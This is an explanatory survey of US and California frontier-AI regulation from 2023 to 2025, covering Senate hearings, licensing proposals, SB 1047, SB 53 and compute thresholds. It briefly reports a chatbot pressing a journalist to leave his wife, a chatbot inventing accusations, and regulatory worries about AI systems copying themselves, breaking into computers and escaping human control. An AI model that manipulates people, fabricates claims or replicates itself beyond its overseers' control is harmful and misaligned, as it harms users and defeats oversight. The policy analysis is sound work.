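Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, focused on how little developers understand their models. He argued that a language model learns to imitate human writing and may absorb the goals people write with, such as persuading, selling or winning affection. He cited a Microsoft chatbot that spent pages telling a journalist to leave his wife. A model could also produce such a conversation by copying romantic fiction, without having a goal of its own. Russell argued that nobody could look inside the chatbot to find out whether it had one.

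He told the senators that scientists therefore "do not know how to write down a useful safety criterion" that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He said they also had no safe standard design that a law could require, as regulators have for nuclear power stations.

Russell therefore proposed to regulate how AI systems behave. The government would order a company to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists to make biological weapons or defamed a real person. The company could sell it again only after demonstrating that the behaviour would not recur. He wrote that this would not prove a system safe, but that companies that risked losing their product would spend more on understanding it. He also asked for a shutdown mechanism in every system, registration of hardware and possibly of large training runs, a new agency, and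 licences for companies. He noted that around 50,000 restaurants open in the US every year even though each needs about ten permits.

The restaurant comparison is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork, but it is less useful on safety, because a health inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like. By Russell's own account, ChatGPT had already invented accusations against a law professor and an Australian mayor, so his defamation rule would have taken it off the market in 2023, probably along with its competitors. He accepted that, writing "so be it" if a company could not show that its product met the criteria, but no senator at the hearing went that far.

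### What the senators asked

Five senators attended the July hearing, which lasted two and a quarter hours, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election, and much of the first hour went to faked videos, labels for AI-generated content, and whether Spotify recommends enough women in country music. Hawley asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei guessed a low double-digit percentage. Hawley also raised a report that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

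Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell wanted an agency and the removal of systems that break the rules. Bengio wanted as much investment in safety as in making AI more capable. Amodei wanted testing to start quickly, whether a new or an existing agency ran it, and told senators to aim for 2025 or 2026. All three nodded when Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious incidents.

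### From Microsoft to the former insiders

On 12 September 2023 the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Hartzog warned mainly against half measures such as audits and transparency rules, which he thought companies could turn into box-ticking without changing their business. Two hearings in early 2024, on journalism and on faked election material, had little to do with frontier AI.

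The Senate returned to the subject on 17 September 2024, at a hearing with AI company insiders (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member at Georgetown University; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let hundreds of its engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A university scientist could not have supplied that evidence. Saunders and Toner asked Congress to protect whistleblowers.

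### Who testified, and what they took for granted

In March 2026 Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of recordings. Leach first listed the 21 witnesses by affiliation, then grouped statements, mostly about three lines long, into themes. The question throughout was which ideas about AI witnesses and senators shared. Counted from Leach's list, the witnesses were:

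| Affiliation | Number | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company executives | 8 | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith and the heads of three companies working on synthetic media |
| Technology researchers called as insiders | 2 | Mitchell, Saunders |
| Academics with past or present industry ties | 3 | Marcus, Bengio, Toner |
| Other academics | 4 | Russell, Hartzog, Harris, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis |
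| Media companies and trade associations | 3 | Condé Nast, News Media Alliance, National Association of Broadcasters |
| State government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Eight of the 21 witnesses on the list were technology executives, and 13 had some tie to the industry, or 14 counting Harris's years at Meta, which the list omits. These figures support a weaker claim than Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. No witness came from a trade union or a civil rights organisation.

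Leach found three shared assumptions. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's systems might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet, while Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second was that AI is inevitable. Dally and Senator Cory Booker both said the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development because he thought the industry was in a gold rush. The third was that American companies building AI advance American values, which makes strict regulation seem foreign. Leach argues that these assumptions drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and heavy energy use.

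Leach chose examples and did not count how often each theme appeared, so the quotations show that these ideas were present but not how common they were. Some of the July testimony also conflicts with these themes. Amodei told the senators that a slowdown might be necessary, Bengio wanted some systems banned, and Hawley spoke at length about existing harm to Kenyan contractors. Leach also criticises Russell for valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion without giving evidence at the hearing. Russell gave his reasoning in his written statement, where he said such an AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would mean a roughly tenfold increase in world output. The figure is the value of complete success, and he did not estimate how likely that was.

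Leach's point about inevitability is stronger. Blumenthal mentioned a pause only to say it would not happen. None of the three July witnesses pressed for one, although Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter that March asking for a six-month pause.

### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer organised nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. The first, on 13 September, had 22 participants and was closed to the press and the public, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. The Daily Beast (2023) counted 13 technology chief executives among them, apparently including Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had left those jobs years earlier. Researchers and labour leaders also took part, including Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, president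 of the AFL-CIO union federation, according to German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*.

The mix of attendees varied with the subject. The October forum on innovation included the investor Marc Andreessen, the president of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a computer scientist from Brown University, according to FedScoop. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter calling for a pause, gave the forum five policy recommendations. At the national security forum, two of the 21 attendees came from civil society groups and one from a union, and most of the others worked in technology or defence, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

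Scientists worried about loss of control had their own forum on 6 December, called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Each participant could submit up to five pages. Bengio took part, as did Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. He told the senators that the regulatory approach of the past 50 years would not work for it.

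Critics objected to both the guest list and the format. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer to complain that companies dominated the conversation, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). Schumer replied that the group was balanced. Some senators disliked meeting behind closed doors and being barred from speaking or asking questions, the German Marshall Fund noted. Young defended the forums, saying they let senators explore subjects in depth while the committees kept control of legislation. Executives may also speak more frankly in private, but senators who could not ask questions could not press those who were evasive.

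The four organisers, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024 and wrote that more than 150 experts had taken part in the forums. Most of their recommendations concerned funding and further study. They supported raising federal spending on civilian AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year, more work on testing methods, and a national privacy law. On safety, they asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. Amodei had already recommended in July 2023 that it do so for every new and more powerful model. The roadmap did not propose a licensing system or a new regulator. A coalition of civil society groups thought the senators had listened too much to industry and published a "shadow report" in reply.

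### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and what Congress enacted

On 8 September 2023, six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law that included much of what the witnesses had recommended. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before release and report incidents.

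| Proposal | Support in the 2023 testimony | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Altman, Bengio, Russell | Licences for advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Not enacted |
| New agency | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Independent oversight body | Not enacted |
| Outside audits or tests | Amodei, Bengio, Russell | Power to audit companies seeking licences | Not enacted; voluntary federal testing |
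| Liability | Bengio; all three July witnesses nodded to private lawsuits | Lawsuits by people harmed, without the legal shield that protects websites | Not enacted |

Russell wanted a mechanism that would shut down a system if it began copying itself. Blumenthal told the July hearing that Microsoft called this requirement "safety brakes". The framework also included safety brakes, but it described them as telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting a human review it. That would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but it would not stop a system that was copying itself.

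Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a separate bill to deny AI companies the immunity that Section 230, a 1996 law, gives websites for what their users post. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote in December 2023, but the Republican Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Members of Congress were still introducing bills to create an AI regulator in 2026.

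The executive branch came closer to what the scientists had asked for. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. NIST, which Amodei had proposed as the overseer, set up the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the institute, whose tests remain voluntary for developers.

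### Did licensing favour the companies that asked for it?

Opponents of licensing saw a risk of regulatory capture in Altman's proposal. The paperwork would cost a start-up about as much as it would cost OpenAI, so it would burden the start-up more. An agency would also need staff who understood frontier AI, and most people who did worked for the companies it would regulate. The July witnesses' concerns about open models, which anyone can download and modify, added to the suspicion of capture. Bengio wanted companies to stop releasing large open models. Amodei thought the existing ones carried limited risk but worried about their successors. Limits on open releases would have hurt Meta and helped companies that kept their models closed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

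Altman answered that oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). He wanted the law to spare small companies and open-source projects, but a start-up would need a licence as soon as it began to catch up with OpenAI.

A better reply to the charge that licensing was meant to keep out competitors is that Russell and Bengio also supported it. Russell had no AI product to protect, and Bengio, who ran an academic institute, wanted many of the licensed organisations to serve public goals so that a few companies could not hold all the power. The large companies were also divided, since IBM opposed Altman's plan from the start. In May 2025 Altman himself told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release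 would be "disastrous". If he had supported licensing in 2023 to keep competitors out, he had since changed his mind about whether it was to his advantage.

Blumenthal took the other half of the objection, the risk of regulatory capture, seriously. He told the July witnesses that "agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and that private lawsuits were a good check on it. The framework would also have imposed conflict-of-interest rules on the oversight body's staff. Licensing is the proposal most vulnerable to capture, because officials decide who may compete. A published test that applies to everyone leaves officials less discretion, and people can sue a company without an agency's permission. But courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would face the same scientific gap as regulators.

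### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in Congress and federal agencies to work on AI. Politico also reported that Rounds, Young and Heinrich, Schumer's partners in the forums, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given money to OpenAI and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. Critics said the network was steering Congress to focus on speculative catastrophes instead of harms such as bias, and to support licensing rules that would favour OpenAI and Anthropic.

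Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda through its fellows. Its defenders could point out that congressional offices choose which fellows to accept, and that Congress pays too little to hire many AI specialists. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had helped pay for other AI fellows, whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices.

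The roadmap gives some evidence about the fellows' influence. If they were sent to win support for licensing, they failed in the three offices where they were best placed, because Rounds, Young and Heinrich left it out of the roadmap. Blumenthal and Hawley, who did propose licensing, had heard witnesses ask for it in public. Fellows can still affect which experts an office invites and which risks its staff read about first, and neither leaves a public record. Publishing who pays each fellow, whether a foundation or Google, would let outsiders judge part of that influence.

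## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

Congress enacted none of the licensing proposals that scientists had supported in 2023, but California's legislature passed a milder bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it on 7 February, two days after Bengio asked Canadian MPs to require developers to demonstrate a model's safety before they finish training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked a panel of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. The panel reported in June 2025, and three months later Newsom signed another frontier AI bill, SB 53.

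### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeded a set threshold. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included similar losses from serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harms where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

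Before training a model, a developer had to set up protections against theft, be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for unreasonable risks and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the full text to the state attorney general on request.

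Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would judge this itself, because the bill did not require a government agency's approval.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the company was complying with these duties, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. Cloud computing companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the computing threshold.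 The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for research and innovation that benefits the public, but only if the state budget paid for it.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sought fines, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. A court would have considered whether the developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similar models, rather than holding it responsible for harm however careful it had been.

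### How the bill changed before it passed

Outside groups can sponsor a bill in California, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The advocacy group Encode Justice co-sponsored this bill, and its vice-president of political affairs told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected the opposition to be so large. Bengio wrote that leading AI and legal experts had helped develop the bill.

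Opponents also influenced the bill. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and runs an investment fund for AI companies, attacked an earlier draft in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The draft would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and allowed a five-member board to charge them fees and dictate standards. Ng thought the board would become a target for lobbying and regulatory capture. Legislators removed the threat of prison for perjury and replaced the board with one of nine members, who could not hold a financial interest in the companies it regulated. Anthropic at first opposed the bill but decided after several amendments that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to VentureBeat.

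The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The case for the bill

On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed how much it left out, including licences, government permission to train or release a model, and strict liability. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for licences a year earlier, so they were now supporting much less than they had wanted.

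The four professors accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them probable and serious enough to justify safety testing. They thought some could emerge within years rather than decades. Some investors had dismissed these dangers as science fiction, and Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This reply is incomplete, because a company would pay for audits and paperwork whether or not the danger was real.

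They had a better answer to the prediction that start-ups would leave the state. Very few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, and the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

In a separate article in Fortune, Bengio (2024) repeated his argument from Ottawa that voluntary promises put careful companies at a disadvantage. Large developers had already promised to take many of the precautions in the bill, in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and he wanted the law to make those promises binding. He also wrote that society cannot let companies "grade their own homework", although he praised the bill in the same article for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. The annual audit only partly resolves this tension, because an auditor could find that a company had run the tests it promised to run but would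 not have to decide whether the model was safe. Fortune noted that Wiener's office had helped to arrange the article.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement of support in September. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Hinton endorsed the statement. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead" had given many supporters a distorted view of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. This might explain some employees' views, but not those of Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who did not work for an AI company. LeCun's employer also had an interest of its own, since Meta gave away its models for others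 to build on.

### The effect on open models and academic research

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published the most influential academic argument against the bill in an essay for Fortune. Li (2024) objected that the bill would make a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it, although no developer can predict every use. She also warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could switch off. She argued that university researchers would suffer most because they study companies' open models and cannot afford to train comparable ones.

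The worry about the shutdown requirement was largely mistaken. Gary Marcus, who had testified to the US Senate in 2023, pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei* that it did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The final text limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled. Li also thought the bill would cover universities if public investment ever let them train models costing $100 million, which was possible but unlikely to happen soon.

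Her point about liability was stronger, and the shutdown exemption did not address it. Developers had to explain in their protocols how their tests accounted for later changes to a model, including the removal of safeguards. Anyone can make such changes to an open model without telling the company. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that tracking them is essentially impossible. A cautious company might therefore keep its best models closed, and academics would lose access to them even though they were not regulated themselves.

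Other scientists made the same prediction in starker terms. LeCun said there would be no academic research on large models without open AI, according to The Nation (2024). Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the bill would end the open development that safety research depends on. He and his Berkeley colleague Ion Stoica were the first two signatories of *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. The list had 228 entries, including at least four duplicates. Most of the other signatories were company founders, engineers and investors.

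Supporters did not deny that companies might release fewer open models. Dozens of academics, many of whom used open models in their own work, argued in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that developers should not release a model if doing so posed a real and unreasonable risk, because they could never withdraw it. Bengio wrote that people had already used an open model to produce child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, in breach of its developer's terms of use.

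The two groups therefore agreed on the direction of the effect but disagreed about its size and value, and nobody could measure the effect in advance. Supporters said no existing model was large enough to be covered, so the bill would not have taken any away from researchers in 2024. The loss would have come later, if companies decided to keep future models closed.

### Regulating the technology or its uses

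Ng's main objection was that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology rather than the particular applications that cause harm. In his TIME essay, he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Legislators regulate the blender, and nobody expects the motor's manufacturer to guarantee that customers won't build bombs. He preferred laws against specific abuses, such as sexual deepfakes and fake product reviews.

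The academics who supported the bill asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause mass casualties. The criminal would be guilty, but punishment would not undo the harm, and the developer might have been able to prevent it. The comparison with motors is also limited, because a model might explain how to build a bomb, which a motor cannot do. Ng's approach works for abuses that legislators can name and police can investigate. It is less convincing for the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because enforcement would come too late.

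His other objection, which was harder to answer, was that leading researchers did not agree on what harms a model might enable or which safeguards would be appropriate. A developer could do what seemed reasonable at the time and then face a jury years later, when opinions had changed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, added in the veto letter that companies would protect themselves by copying one another, which would discourage new approaches to safety.

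The academic supporters saw the vague standard as an advantage because a duty to take reasonable care could change with the science, whereas a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. They also reassured critics that a developer would owe damages only after a catastrophe it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent. This was true of damages, but the attorney general could also seek a fine for an imminent threat. Courts apply the same standard to doctors and engineers, but in those fields they can consult established professional practice. For AI developers in 2024, courts would have had only a few years of voluntary practice to compare.

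### Newsom's veto

Members of Congress raised some of the scientists' objections with California officials. Eight of them asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, sided with Li, according to Fortune (2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener that his bill focused on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems in its basic design.

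Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it selected models by their cost and training compute instead of the danger they posed (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict rules on large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

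These objections imply that the bill was both too narrow, because small models can be dangerous, and too broad, because large models doing harmless work need no rules. A rule based on measured risk would meet both objections, but there was no accepted way to measure that risk. Classifying models by where people use them would leave the same gap as Canada's list of high-impact uses. Senator Wiener complained in a statement that the veto left the most powerful AI companies without binding restrictions.

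Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and said it might have to do so without Congress. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that on the same day he announced he had enlisted experts to help.

### How the panel wrote its report

Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto, became a senior adviser. The 23 contributors came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment, and none represented an AI company.

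The panel's 24 reviewers included Bengio, Lessig and three other signatories of the academics' letter supporting SB 1047, as well as Stoica, who had opposed the bill. Gillian Hadfield, who had testified in Ottawa, and Helen Toner, who had testified in Washington, were also reviewers.

The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 60 responses, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter of them. The panel summarised the criticisms without naming the respondents, which protected their privacy but prevented outsiders from seeing whose suggestions it had adopted.

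The final report of 17 June strengthened the draft with new evidence of risk, a discussion of whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, and a response to the objection that compulsory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech. It was more critical of laws that rely only on training compute, and it covered in more detail how state rules relate to federal ones. Federal attempts to pre-empt, or override, state laws have since made that question more urgent.

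### What the panel recommended

Newsom had asked for evidence, and the panel began by broadening what counts as evidence. Besides observed harm, Bommasani and colleagues accepted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. They argued that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. They quoted the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. In response, they favoured laws that would produce more evidence.

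The historical cases supported disclosure because tobacco and oil companies had information about their products' harms that the public lacked. Some commenters thought the comparison was unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports voluntarily. The panel kept the comparison but wrote that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

It also used figures from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates 14 major developers on how much they disclose. They scored an average of 34 per cent on training data, 31 per cent on measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent on the effects of their models after release. The panel wanted developers to disclose more about these subjects, and about security and pre-release testing. It described this policy as "trust but verify".

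The panel relied partly on outsiders for verification. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access to the model or facing a lawsuit. The panel recommended legal protection for such work. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised defining incidents narrowly at first, so that regulators would not miss important cases among many minor ones. The panel acknowledged, citing evidence from vaccines, that even mandatory systems suffer from underreporting.

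The panel did not endorse or oppose any bill, but its eight principles overlap with parts of SB 1047:

| SB 1047 | The panel's eight principles |
|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | More public information about safety practices and testing |
| Annual outside audit | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for researchers |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users |
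| Whistleblower protection | Supported |
| Computing and cost thresholds | Thresholds that match a law's purpose and change over time |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | No equivalent |
| Ability to shut a model down | No equivalent |
| Fines and damages | No equivalent |
| Checks on cloud customers | No equivalent |
| Board of Frontier Models | Existing authorities where possible |

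The panel suggested that legislators consider whistleblower protections that cover contractors and apply to reports of serious risks even where no law had been broken. SB 1047 had already included both provisions.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the panel's final report, and the bill was then awaiting the governor's decision. Bommasani and colleagues described New York's proposal as a way for frontier AI companies to adopt and publish safety protocols for the most severe risks, with annual third-party audits. In that form, it was closer to SB 1047 than the panel's principles were, because the panel recommended outside evaluation without setting a timetable.

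### Why the panel had more success

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The legislature had passed that earlier bill by wide margins, but the scientists who wrote letters supporting it failed to persuade Newsom. He had commissioned the panel himself, and its members had nine months to address his demand for evidence directly, whereas the letter-writers were defending a bill that he could only sign or reject.

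The panel's membership probably helped too. Critics of SB 1047 had led and advised the panel, and supporters had reviewed its draft, so neither group could easily dismiss recommendations such as whistleblower protection as the other's agenda. The four professors had praised the same protection in 2024, but as part of a bill that Li and her allies opposed.

The evidence had also changed. OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. The panel cited both, along with a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. The professors had predicted that within a year it would become clearer that rejecting SB 1047 was a mistake. These results support their view of how fast capabilities would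 advance, although none showed that a model had caused a catastrophe. Newsom's concern about cheaper models also gained support, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less training compute.

The federal government was also doing less. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. By the time the panel reported, President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI and his administration had renamed the institute.

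These changes make it hard to say how much the panel itself achieved. The panel also asked for less than SB 1047's supporters had. Its principles included neither a ban on releasing dangerous models nor new liability, the parts of the bill that had most alarmed open-model developers. The governance of open models had divided the scientists most sharply in 2024, but the panel treated it as outside its scope and summarised the comments it received on the subject.

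## The computing threshold as a legal definition of frontier AI

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both defined the AI models they covered as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This is a computing threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A phrase such as "the most capable models" would have left companies and courts to argue over which models were covered. Scientists broadly agree that more training compute tends to make a model more capable, but they disagree about how well compute predicts danger.

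### Why legislators chose training compute

Companies need to know whether a law covers them in time to comply, and regulators need to be able to check. Bommasani and colleagues explained in their report to Newsom that training compute meets both needs reasonably well. A developer estimates compute when budgeting for a model, but can learn what the model can do only by training and testing it. SB 1047's first duties would have applied before training, so a threshold based on test results would have come too late. Researchers have fairly standard methods for counting operations, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to confirm the figure. The panel cited an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few visibly complied.

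A threshold also spares small developers. American banking law similarly reserves its closest supervision for banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $139 million if an AI chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It would take about 69 million chip-hours, or more than nine months on 10,000 chips. Training with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

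### From an executive order to two statutes

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until the commerce secretary wrote a fuller technical definition. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

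Before anyone replaced the placeholder figure, Bengio suggested it to Canadian MPs for his proposed registry, and Wiener put it into SB 1047 alongside the $100 million cost test. Under the bill, anyone who modified a covered model would have become responsible for the new version if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have remained responsible for smaller modifications, the ones that worried Li and other defenders of open models.

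At 2024 prices the two tests covered nearly the same models, but that would have changed as computing got cheaper. If the price halved, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also weigh other evidence, including test results, energy use and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold.

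SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the cost test. It counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework.

| Rule | Computing threshold | Money test | Who can change the threshold | Fate |
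|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | None | Commerce secretary | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None | European Commission | In force |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | State officials, by regulation | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force |

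According to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the provisions he added to SB 53 in July 2025 drew on the expert panel's recommendations. He followed its advice on thresholds only in part. The panel had advised against using training compute alone, and SB 53 combines compute with revenue. But the panel had also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small developer can build an influential model. Under SB 53, a developer with little revenue has only the lighter duties, however capable its model is.

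### How to estimate the number of operations

Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's number of parameters and the number of tokens it was trained on. Parameters are the adjustable values inside the network, and tokens are the words or parts of words that make up the training text.

For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how to reduce the error in the model's prediction. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because it must calculate how each parameter contributed to the error and also pass the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds four operations, for a total of six:

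operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
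| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

The trillion-parameter model reaches California's computing threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens, but its behaviour does not change at that point. Risk rises gradually, and any threshold has to be set somewhere along that rise.

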